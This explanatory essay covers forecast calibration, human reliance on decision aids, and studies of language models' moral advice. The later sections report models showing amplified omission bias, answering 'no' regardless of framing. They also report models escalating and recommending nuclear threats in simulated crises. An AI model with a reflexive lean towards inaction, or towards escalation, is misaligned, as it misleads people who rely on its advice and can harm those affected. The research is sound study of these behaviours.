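On a reliability diagram, the points for a calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that events happened more often than forecast, which is the dangerous error when a system advises against acting. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases.

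Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose the computer gave half the rockets in the lowest bin a 1% chance of hitting and the other half a 7% chance, and 4% of each half hit. That bin's point would lie exactly on the diagonal. But a crew with plenty of interceptors and an action threshold of 1.1% would have let the first half through when it should have fired.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts without grouping them into bins. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

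A forecast can be calibrated and still useless. Suppose 70 of 1,000 rockets will hit a town unless someone stops them. Computer A gives every rocket a 7% chance of hitting. Computer B gives 900 rockets a 4% chance, and 36 of them are on course to hit. It gives the other 100 a 34% chance, and 34 of them are on course to hit. Both computers are calibrated, but only B separates the rockets by risk. If the computers advise firing only at rockets with at least a 10% chance of hitting, A never advises firing and all 70 hit. B advises firing at 100 rockets, and if interceptors work nine times in ten, they stop about 31 of the 70 that would have hit.

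A and B have similar Brier scores, 0.065 and 0.057, even though they differ greatly in usefulness. The Brier score can also make a serious error look minor. If rockets hit 12% of the time, a computer that gives them a 4% chance scores 0.112, while one that correctly gives 12% scores 0.106. With a threshold of 10% for firing, that error changes the advice from firing to holding fire. An air force that wants to check its advice to hold fire would therefore do better with a reliability diagram that has narrow bins around the threshold.

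Calibrating a model brings its stated probabilities closer to actual frequencies but doesn't make it better at telling cases apart. Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast rain in Australia, then adjusted its probabilities using past outcomes. The expected calibration error fell from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but the share of days on which the network correctly predicted rain or no rain stayed between 79% and 80%.

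### Forty hits in a thousand

Suppose crews let through 1,000 rockets, each with a forecast 4% chance of hitting, and 40 hit. Crews whose screens showed "4%" would see an accurate forecast, while crews whose screens showed "safe" would see the same computer fail 40 times. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggest that stating the uncertainty might increase trust because a forecast may seem more correct if the outcome falls within the range it predicted.

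The drawback is that a stated probability is hard to prove wrong. Suppose the computer says 4% but the true rate is 8%. An observer counts hits and wants no more than a 5% chance of faulting an accurate forecast, along with an 80% chance of detecting the error. The number of let-through rockets needed is approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the stated rate and *p*₁ the true one. With 4% and 8%, *n* is about 190. An accurate forecast would then produce about 8 hits and the faulty one about 15. If the true rate is 12%, about 55 rockets are enough.

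An air force could run this check by pooling the records of every battery. A single soldier probably couldn't, and is more likely to judge the computer by one or two memorable hits. Soldiers therefore lose trust in the word "safe" too quickly and can go on trusting a wrong "4%" for too long.

### When acting hides the outcome

Feedback is one-sided when people see the result of one choice but not what the other would have led to. Someone who holds back finds out whether the harm comes, but someone who acts often can't tell whether there was any harm to prevent, so wrongly overriding advice not to act looks like a success.

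If an AI system recommends inaction 100 times, each time accurately forecasting a 4% chance of harm, a person who follows every recommendation will see four harms on average. A person who always overrides the system with an intervention that works every time will see none, so overriding looks better judged by experience alone, even though about 96 of the 100 interventions were needless.

A person who overrides the advice also doesn't learn whether the forecast was right. The check described above counts only cases where people followed the advice, so someone who overrides half of it needs about 380 recommendations to detect a true rate of 8%. Even then, if doctors give antibiotics to the sickest patients with a low test result, the patients they leave untreated are healthier than average, and the test will look safer than it is.

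How much people can learn about what would have happened without intervention depends on the setting. An air force can calculate from the radar track where an intercepted unguided rocket would have landed, and could show the crew within minutes. For detained defendants, even researchers can only estimate, for whole groups, what would have happened if they had been released. Treated patients fall in between. A laboratory may later find a virus or bacteria, but recovery is weak evidence that the drug was needed, because the patient might have recovered without it.

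Feedback can help people use a good machine better. In their product-inspection experiment, Wiczorek and Meyer told half of the students after every decision whether it had been right. With this feedback, students who had the better aid trusted it more, used it more and made more accurate decisions. Students with the worse aid still used it despite the feedback, although they were more accurate than it was. The students got feedback on both passed and rejected products, but judges get it only for defendants who go free, so courts can't expect the same improvement from experience.

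### Misses and false alarms

If people responded to each kind of error separately, false alarms would lower only compliance and misses would lower only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help and another had a perfect spoken alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials:

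- The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures, but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials.
- The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm, but announced only 8 of the 40 failures.

False alarms reduced compliance. Students took 1.7 seconds to respond to a correct alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid and 0.4 seconds to respond to one from either of the other aids. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students knew that an alarm from the miss-prone aid was always right.

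False alarms also reduced reliance. Students who rely on a silent alarm can ignore the gauge and concentrate on the joystick, so Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how far the target strayed before any alarm sounded. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid and between about 100 and 130 in the other two groups. The false-alarm group did significantly worse than the group with the perfect aid, even though its aid had never missed a failure.

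These students still accepted the all-clear after checking the gauge. When the false-alarm-prone aid stayed silent for a whole trial, they agreed that nothing was wrong 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid. They may also have looked at the gauge early because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so early silence usually meant that an alarm was coming. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that a head start should have made responses faster, not slower. With only about eight students per group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

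The result agrees with the visual-scanning experiment described earlier, in which reliance depended on how often warnings were correct. But this effect may be limited, because in the research Drnec and colleagues reviewed, the share of correct warnings strongly affected reliance only when it was below 75%.

Sound advice can easily fall below that level. When missing a harm is far worse than acting needlessly, a system should advise action even when harm is unlikely, and most of its warnings will then be false. Computer B was perfectly calibrated, yet 66 of the 100 rockets it advised firing at would have missed. A crew that learned this might start checking the computer's advice to hold fire as well. Showing crews where intercepted rockets would have landed would reveal their needless overrides, but also every false alarm.

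Drivers may be similarly sensitive. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) asked 46 licensed drivers to locate hazards in dashcam clips as fast as they could. Every clip contained a hazard, and a beep warned of 80% of them. An early beep helped drivers respond about 0.4 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 48 drivers, half the clips contained no hazard and some beeps were false alarms. The beeps did not measurably change how fast or accurately drivers detected real hazards, whether the warning system was right 80% or 50% of the time. False alarms may not fully explain this, because hazards were also less common and drivers were already locating 93% of them correctly.

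### Fewer false alarms or more information

A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the action threshold, but this causes more false all-clears. LeClerc (2014) tested this trade-off with a computer game about icy roads in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the experiment separately in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

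In LeClerc's experiment, players managed a road company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. If a player didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the penalty was $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Players who did well earned a few real dollars. Some players had a decision aid that advised them each night either to salt or not to salt, and half of these players also saw the chance of freezing. LeClerc varied how high that chance had to be before the aid advised salting.

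The table shows the advice at each threshold and the average expected cost of players' decisions, which is calculated from the true probabilities so that luck doesn't affect it. The numbers of false all-clears are derived from the 18 nights when it froze.

| Aid advises salting from | "Salt" (false alarms) | "Do not salt" (false all-clears) | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
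|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 (38) | 4 (0) | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 (29) | 15 (2) | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 (18) | 30 (6) | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 (8) | 45 (11) | $1,042 | $997 |

Players who saw only a temperature forecast had an average cost of $1,084, so the advice with the most false alarms did not reduce players' costs. Trust tended to rise as false alarms became rarer, but players' use of the advice did not increase to match. At thresholds of 20% and 30%, players who received the advice made the recommended choice about 16% more often than players without an aid. At 40%, the advice had no effect on their choices, and almost a quarter of the "do not salt" recommendations were false all-clears.

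Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to players who had only the advice. Keeping it at 20% and adding the probability saved them $59 a night and made them follow the advice more often. This is evidence against tuning an aid to please its users. Designers can leave the threshold at the level the costs justify and show people why a warning may have been right even if the event it warned of didn't happen.

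### Whether a number helps people hold back

LeClerc's experiments from before the thesis, presented in Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), show more precisely what the probability changed. In this version, 304 students played a game that lasted 120 nights. The penalty was $6,000, so players should have salted when the chance of freezing was 17% or more. All of them saw a temperature forecast, and three of the four groups also saw either advice, a percentage, or a frequency such as "20 out of 100 days like this".

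The nights closest to the threshold are the best test of restraint. These results come from players who began with the more accurate set of forecasts:

| Players saw the temperature and | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Did not salt when it was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 30% | 51% |
| advice | 22% | 51% |
| a frequency | 21% | 54% |
| a percentage | 10% | 65% |

Players in the advice group overrode 22% of recommendations not to salt and 51% of recommendations to salt. New York's judges and the French doctors showed the opposite pattern, but nobody would blame a student for an icy road in a game, and players could see that most of the salt they paid for was unnecessary.

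Players who saw the percentage salted on 10% of the nights when they should not have salted, a third of the rate among players who saw only the temperature. But they also more often failed to salt when they should have. Close to the threshold, the percentage mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, perhaps because a 20% chance of freezing sounds too low to justify spending $1,000. Over all nights with the more accurate forecasts, players who saw a percentage or frequency still did better, losing about $90 a night compared with the best possible strategy, against $127 for players given advice and $140 for those who saw only the temperature. They also trusted the forecasts more.

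Explaining the advice did not have the same benefit. In a second experiment, some players read how the aid calculated its threshold, and others read why following its advice would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust. LeClerc suggests that people want to apply their own tolerance for risk, which they can do with a probability but not with a recommendation alone. This fits the combat identification experiments, in which soldiers' aids became more useful once people knew how reliable the aids were.

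A third experiment combined advice with the chance of freezing, stated as a percentage or a frequency. On nights with a 10–16% chance, players overrode 17% of recommendations not to salt when they saw a percentage and 13% when they saw a frequency. Players who saw only the temperature salted on 27% of such nights. Advice with a frequency also avoided most of the excess restraint, as players failed to salt on 51% of the nights just above the threshold, compared with 55% for players who saw only the temperature.

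Showing numbers did not significantly improve decisions or trust among players in the first experiment who began with worse forecasts, which were wrong by 6.5°F on average instead of 3.3°F. When the forecasts improved halfway through, these players' trust rose from 2.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale, while players who had started with the better forecasts had rated the same forecasts 2.9. LeClerc concludes that lost trust could not be regained, though the ratings partly recovered. An agency that introduces a new forecasting system before it works well may still be trusted less long after it has fixed the system.

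People can also take a number seriously and still override it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) asked 89 people to estimate how much of a display was blue or orange, then showed them a machine's estimate and let them revise their own. The most common strategy was to average the two. A crew member who did the same with risks would average a hunch of 20% and a forecast of 4% to get 12%. If the threshold for firing were 10%, that person would fire at the rocket despite giving the computer as much weight as their own judgement.

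### Confidence in an answer

The salting experiments concern the probability of an event, as a forecast of a rocket's impact does. Most recent experiments with AI concern the machine's confidence that its own answer is correct. Both can express the same forecast, since a 4% chance of a hit is 96% confidence in the label "will miss". But 96% sounds like a reason to hold fire, even though a crew with plenty of interceptors and a firing threshold of 1.1% should shoot. Confidence in a label reflects how likely the machine is to be right but not how much harm an error would do.

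People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour had the most, and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The numbers of dots were equal, so people could judge only by the AI's confidence. Over 50 trials, those with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct judgements to 87%, and those with an underconfident AI from 62% to 88%. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the pattern.

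Fifty trials were enough to learn from because the AI was wrong half the time and its confidence differed greatly between right and wrong answers. Someone who used the confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. If rockets hit 4% of the time, 50 trials produce two hits on average, and a crew that fires at some of the rockets sees even fewer. Such quick learning is therefore unlikely to carry over to rare harms.

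Showing people an AI's confidence has less consistent effects on what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people felt slightly more confident in their own decisions when an AI was more certain, averaging 5.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.6.

The kind of explanation that came with the advice did not affect confidence in this 2026 experiment. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that in a question-answering task, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, although the quality of its explanation changed how much the confidence mattered.

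Knowing a machine's overall accuracy may not be enough either. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answer, they were right only 49.8% of the time, which means many of them must have rejected good advice. The more confident they had been at first, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

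*The message matters* describes an experiment with advice that closely resembles an inaction recommendation. People searched images for signs of cancer while a computer displayed "Recall" or "No Recall". They missed more cancers after "No Recall". Adding "Likely" to the messages had no significant overall effect on misses. A vague hedge may therefore do little to make people double-check an all-clear, though the experiment did not compare it with a numerical probability.

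Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between people's trust in an automated adviser and how often they followed it was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how often they followed it. A display that raises trust ratings may not change how often people override the adviser.

### Showing people a different number

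Nizri and colleagues compared calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Calibration alone did not change people's trust or how closely their choices tracked the forecasts.

A deliberate distortion did change their choices. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, holds that people treat small stated probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues used a standard formula for this:

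*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *w* is the weight people give to a stated probability *p*, and γ is 0.71, an estimate for Americans. By this formula, people treat 4% as about 9% and 5% as nearly 11%. A crew with a threshold of 10% would then override sound advice to hold fire whenever the forecast was between about 5% and 10%.

To compensate, Nizri and colleagues reversed the formula and displayed the number that people were expected to perceive as the true probability. A 4% risk would appear as about 1%. In both experiments, distorting calibrated forecasts this way made people's choices follow the forecasts more closely than calibration alone did. Trust ratings again stayed the same.

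Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Vodrahalli and colleagues made an AI appear more confident in its labels than its accuracy justified. People then followed its advice more, and their final decisions became more accurate. The improvement makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, as participants who knew about the 76% accuracy apparently did.

Critics can object that such displays mislead people. A defender can reply that an accurate number also misleads people if they read 4% as 9%, and that their final belief is what matters. That reply depends on knowing how a particular person will misread the number. LeClerc cites research showing that people tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from repeated experience instead of a description. A soldier who has watched hundreds of rockets land in fields may already treat 4% as 1%, and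 a display of 1% would make the error worse.

The distortion also damages the computer's forecasting record. If the computer let 1,000 rockets through and displayed a hit probability of about 1% for each, the crew would expect about 11 hits and see 40. Anyone who checked would conclude that the computer was badly miscalibrated, which would be true of the displayed number. Other people may use that number too, such as a commander working out how many interceptors to keep or a lawyer challenging a decision to detain.

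The evidence for a benefit is also limited. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people's choices followed the forecasts, but following a forecast more closely improves decisions only when the forecast is reliable and people apply the right threshold for acting on it. Participants in the rain experiment had no money at stake, and nobody in either experiment had to live with the consequences of a forecast that turned out badly.

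An accurate display can address the same problem by showing the true probability with the threshold, such as "4% chance of a hit; fire above 10%". Someone who feels that 4% is a lot can then see that it is well below the threshold. LeClerc's third experiment came close to this by combining true probabilities with advice. Players' average expected cost was $1,034 a night with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with only the temperature.

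## Restraint as advice from language models

A display that reads "4% chance of a hit; fire above 10%" shows a crew both the forecast and the rule behind the advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to report a colleague or leave the matter alone usually gets neither. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Its answer typically includes a recommendation and some reasons, but seldom the likelihood of harm or how high that likelihood would have to be for it to recommend acting.

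Language models can also give different advice on the same facts, whereas an air-defence computer should predict the same impact point each time it gets the same radar measurements. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests to GPT-4o for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 42% of the time and advised against it 31% of the time, and most of the other answers avoided a clear yes or no. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, advised pulling it 99% of the time. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to trivial changes in wording, even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

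A model's advice to do nothing may reflect the facts of the case, the wording of the question, chance, or a general leaning towards inaction. Researchers can measure this leaning by asking the same question in two ways.

### Saying no to both versions

In one of Lee and colleagues' dilemmas, you owe an old debt to a close relative who is now successful, while you are short of money. In the first version, you have not started any repayment and must decide whether to start one. In the second, you have scheduled a bank transfer for tomorrow morning and must decide whether to cancel it. In both versions, paying keeps your promise but strains your finances, while not paying breaks your promise but avoids the strain.

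| Start the payment? | Cancel the payment? | Result | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Unpaid in the first version, paid in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Paid in the first version, unpaid in the second | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Paid in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Unpaid in both | Consistent |

A model that answers "no" twice has no stable view about whether you should pay. It has recommended whatever was going to happen anyway.

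A critic could object that answering "no" both times is sometimes reasonable. In the injured deer example, someone might think it wrong to have the animal killed and also wrong to overrule a friend who has decided to do it. Such a person counts as biased because the test is based only on outcomes. The objection is weak when the question is whether to let a rocket fall or a pipe leak, since people then care mostly about the damage.

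### A stronger bias than in people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people in four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that in the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

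In the collective action problems, this leaning can be mistaken for good character. According to figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. They would have seemed almost perfectly altruistic to anyone who tested them only on questions where the altruistic option was to do nothing.

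The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas and found the same bias. The third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models still leaned towards inaction in these conflicts, but people did not. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between a question and its reverse, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

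The fourth study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a helpful chatbot had both biases. The version without that training had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier concluded that efforts to make the model behave well had induced the biases. The study tested only one family of models, so the result may not generalize, but the explanation is plausible because people who rate a chatbot's answers one at a time never see that it would have given the same "no" to the opposite question.

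### From 6% to 55%

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, OMIT, has more dilemmas and tests more models. They had a language model rewrite 680 morally ambiguous dilemmas in pairs, which gave 657 usable pairs. They then had a model answer each pair from the standpoint of five ethical theories, and kept the 218 pairs for which at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The tested models had to answer "yes" or "no" without giving reasons.

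| Model | No to both (omission bias) | Yes to both (action bias) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| *Additional models* | | | |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
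| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

The number after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Lee and colleagues don't claim that this holds generally, because the larger models may also have been trained differently. A model with low omission bias can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate in the main test, but it recommended acting in both versions of almost a quarter of the dilemmas.

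All 13 models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the table doesn't measure how biased those are. The rates also depend on the choice of dilemmas. The eight main models had an average omission bias of about 17% on a random sample of all 657 pairs, compared with 30% on the 218 selected pairs. GPT-4o was among the models that strongly preferred inaction in Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, yet it answered "no" to both versions of only 6% of the pairs in OMIT.

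### Inaction or just the word "no"

In every OMIT question, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that is only biased toward answering "no" would appear to favor inaction.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several biases in how newer models answer moral questions. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials. Huang varied whether the question asked if the model approved of a course of action or opposed it, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. A score of 0 means that a feature of the question had no effect on the answers, and 1 is the largest possible effect.

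With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the word "no" by 0.70 and whichever answer came last by 0.21. It had no clear tendency to reject or approve when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", so some of its 18% omission bias in OMIT may come from its preference for the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference for either word, but it favoured the approving answer by 0.42 with neutral labels. Such a preference could lower a model's omission bias and raise its action bias in a test like OMIT.

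Huang's remedy is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record which course it recommended. About 97.5% of these answers recommended a single course, and second models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually get free-text answers like these, so the yes-no problem may affect them less than the tests suggest. But Huang's dilemmas are choices between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good, not between acting and doing nothing, so the study doesn't show whether a preference for inaction also disappears in free text.

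### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the bias by changing the instructions. The table shows averages for the eight main models.

| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
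| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The last instruction nearly doubled the bias, even though it describes the paired test to the model almost exactly. Lee and colleagues suggest that both failed instructions have the model give a tentative answer first. If that answer is "do nothing", the reasoning that follows may only justify it. The successful instructions put the reasoning before any answer.

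Even these methods only partly worked. In 517 cases, a model had at first answered "no" to both versions. Thinking step by step made the answers consistent in 52% of these cases, left them unchanged in 34% and changed them to "yes" to both in 14%. Stating a principle first raised one model's omission bias, that of Llama 3.1 8B, from 49% to 90%.

Many newer models can reason at length before they answer. In Huang's tests, reasoning greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall yes-no bias. In Sonnet 4.6, it removed the bias towards the last answer but not the bias towards the word itself. At a low reasoning setting, models often did not reason at all, and Sonnet 5 skipped reasoning in 99% of calls.

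### What a biased adviser's advice is worth

A bias towards inaction makes a model's advice to hold back less informative, even if that advice is often right. Suppose a user faces 200 decisions, and holding back is right in half of them. A hypothetical model advises holding back in 90 of the 100 cases where that is right and in 55 of the 100 where it is wrong. Its advice to hold back is therefore right in 90 of 145 cases, or 62%, which is not much better than the 50% the user would expect without the advice.

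If the model recommended restraint in only 10% of the cases where restraint is wrong, the chance would be 90%. The two models recommend restraint equally often when it is right and differ only in how often they recommend it when it is wrong.

The biased model's advice to act is more reliable than its advice to hold back. It recommends acting in 45 of the 100 cases where acting is right and in 10 of the 100 where acting is wrong, so its advice to act is right 45 times in 55, or 82%. A user who knows about the bias should take such a model's rare calls to action seriously and investigate further before accepting its advice to wait.

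The rates in OMIT give similar figures under the generous assumption that one outcome in each pair is better and that a model always chooses it when its two answers are consistent. Ignoring action bias, a model with an omission bias of 55% would then be right about 65% of the time when it recommends holding back, and one with a bias of 18% would be right about 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues measure consistency rather than correctness because real dilemmas often have no agreed better outcome.

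### Escalation in simulated crises

Many language models have not been cautious advisers in simulated military crises, which suggests that they don't lean towards inaction in general. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models ran eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

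In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of these were concessions, and no model ever chose one. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the force they used. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

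GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure. The models were also playing to win against opponents who exploited restraint, so they had less reason to hold back than an adviser whose only task is to find the safest course.

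Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, come closer to actual advice. They told eight models that they were advisers on nuclear decisions, described a crisis and asked for one of five recommendations: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM, like ERNIE a Chinese model) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, as every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of cases. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

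Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10%). Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real policies, since models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

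A country can also do nothing without showing restraint. One question was whether a nuclear power should join a treaty banning nuclear tests. A country that stays out does nothing new, but it remains free to test. Across the arms-control questions, GLM and Gemini advised against cooperating about 70% of the time, even though Gemini was the model most likely to advise against escalating in a crisis. The limited set of options may partly explain this. When the researchers let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

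Nobody has given the same questions to human experts, so the results can't show whether people would have been more restrained. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Together with Cheung and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model's leaning depends on the situation, and that the same type of system can favour inaction in a private moral dilemma but force in a contest between states.

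### How people respond

Cheung and colleagues tested the advice but not its effect on people. Maier told Dolan that it was still an open question how far biased advice sways people's judgement. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, which found that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgement. An experiment on restraint would need to compare how often people follow a chatbot's advice to wait with how often they follow equally good advice to act.

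Two experiments from 2026 examined related behaviour. In the first, Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. The AI advised one group on every decision. It told the other group that it advised selectively, then withheld advice on a random subset of decisions. Its advice was equally sound in both groups, and participants never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

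Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes gave no recommendation, while other participants tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. A confident person has to reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion, so fewer recommendations mean less work. Someone without a firm opinion still has the whole problem to solve when the AI gives no advice. When the AI advised every time, the participants who considered themselves knowledgeable also became less receptive as the session went on, although the advice was good throughout.

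A system that says "no action needed" hundreds of times a day may wear out experienced users in the same way. Designers could send fewer messages, but silence can be ambiguous in a control room or a clinic, as users of the assistant SpotMe found. The experiment measured how people respond to advice they receive, so it can't show how they interpret silence.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five studies of people's own willingness to abstain, with 3,132 participants in total. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in written text, so the AI's answers were almost always wrong.

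In one study, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI less and get more answers right, but those with AI still declined far fewer questions than those without it. The result was similar when the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically.

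The fall in accuracy results from the design and is weak evidence about ordinary use, where AI is often right. The fall in "I don't know" answers is the more general finding. It matters for advice to hold back because someone who waits because a chatbot told them to may consider the question closed, whereas knowing that they lack information would give them a reason to find out more. None of the five studies tested advice to wait, so this is an inference from how people treated wrong facts about films.

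### What good advice to wait would contain

Suppose someone finds a damp patch on the kitchen ceiling at ten in the evening and asks a chatbot whether to call an emergency plumber. In this invented case, the chance that the pipe bursts overnight is 3%, a burst would cause $4,000 of damage, and a visit tonight costs $300 more than one tomorrow. If the visit is sure to prevent the damage, paying for it makes sense above a risk of 7.5% ($300 / $4,000). A useful answer might read:

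> I recommend waiting until morning. The chance of a burst tonight is about 3%, and a burst would cost about $4,000. An emergency visit costs $300 extra, which is worth paying if the chance is above 7.5%. If the patch spreads or starts to drip, I recommend turning off the water and calling immediately.

The forecast is there because people in the road-salting experiments made decisions that cost less when they saw the chance of freezing as well as the advice. Adding the cost of acting lets the user see the threshold for acting and any unexplained leaning towards inaction. If a model put the risk at 20%, above that threshold, and still advised waiting, the user could see the contradiction.

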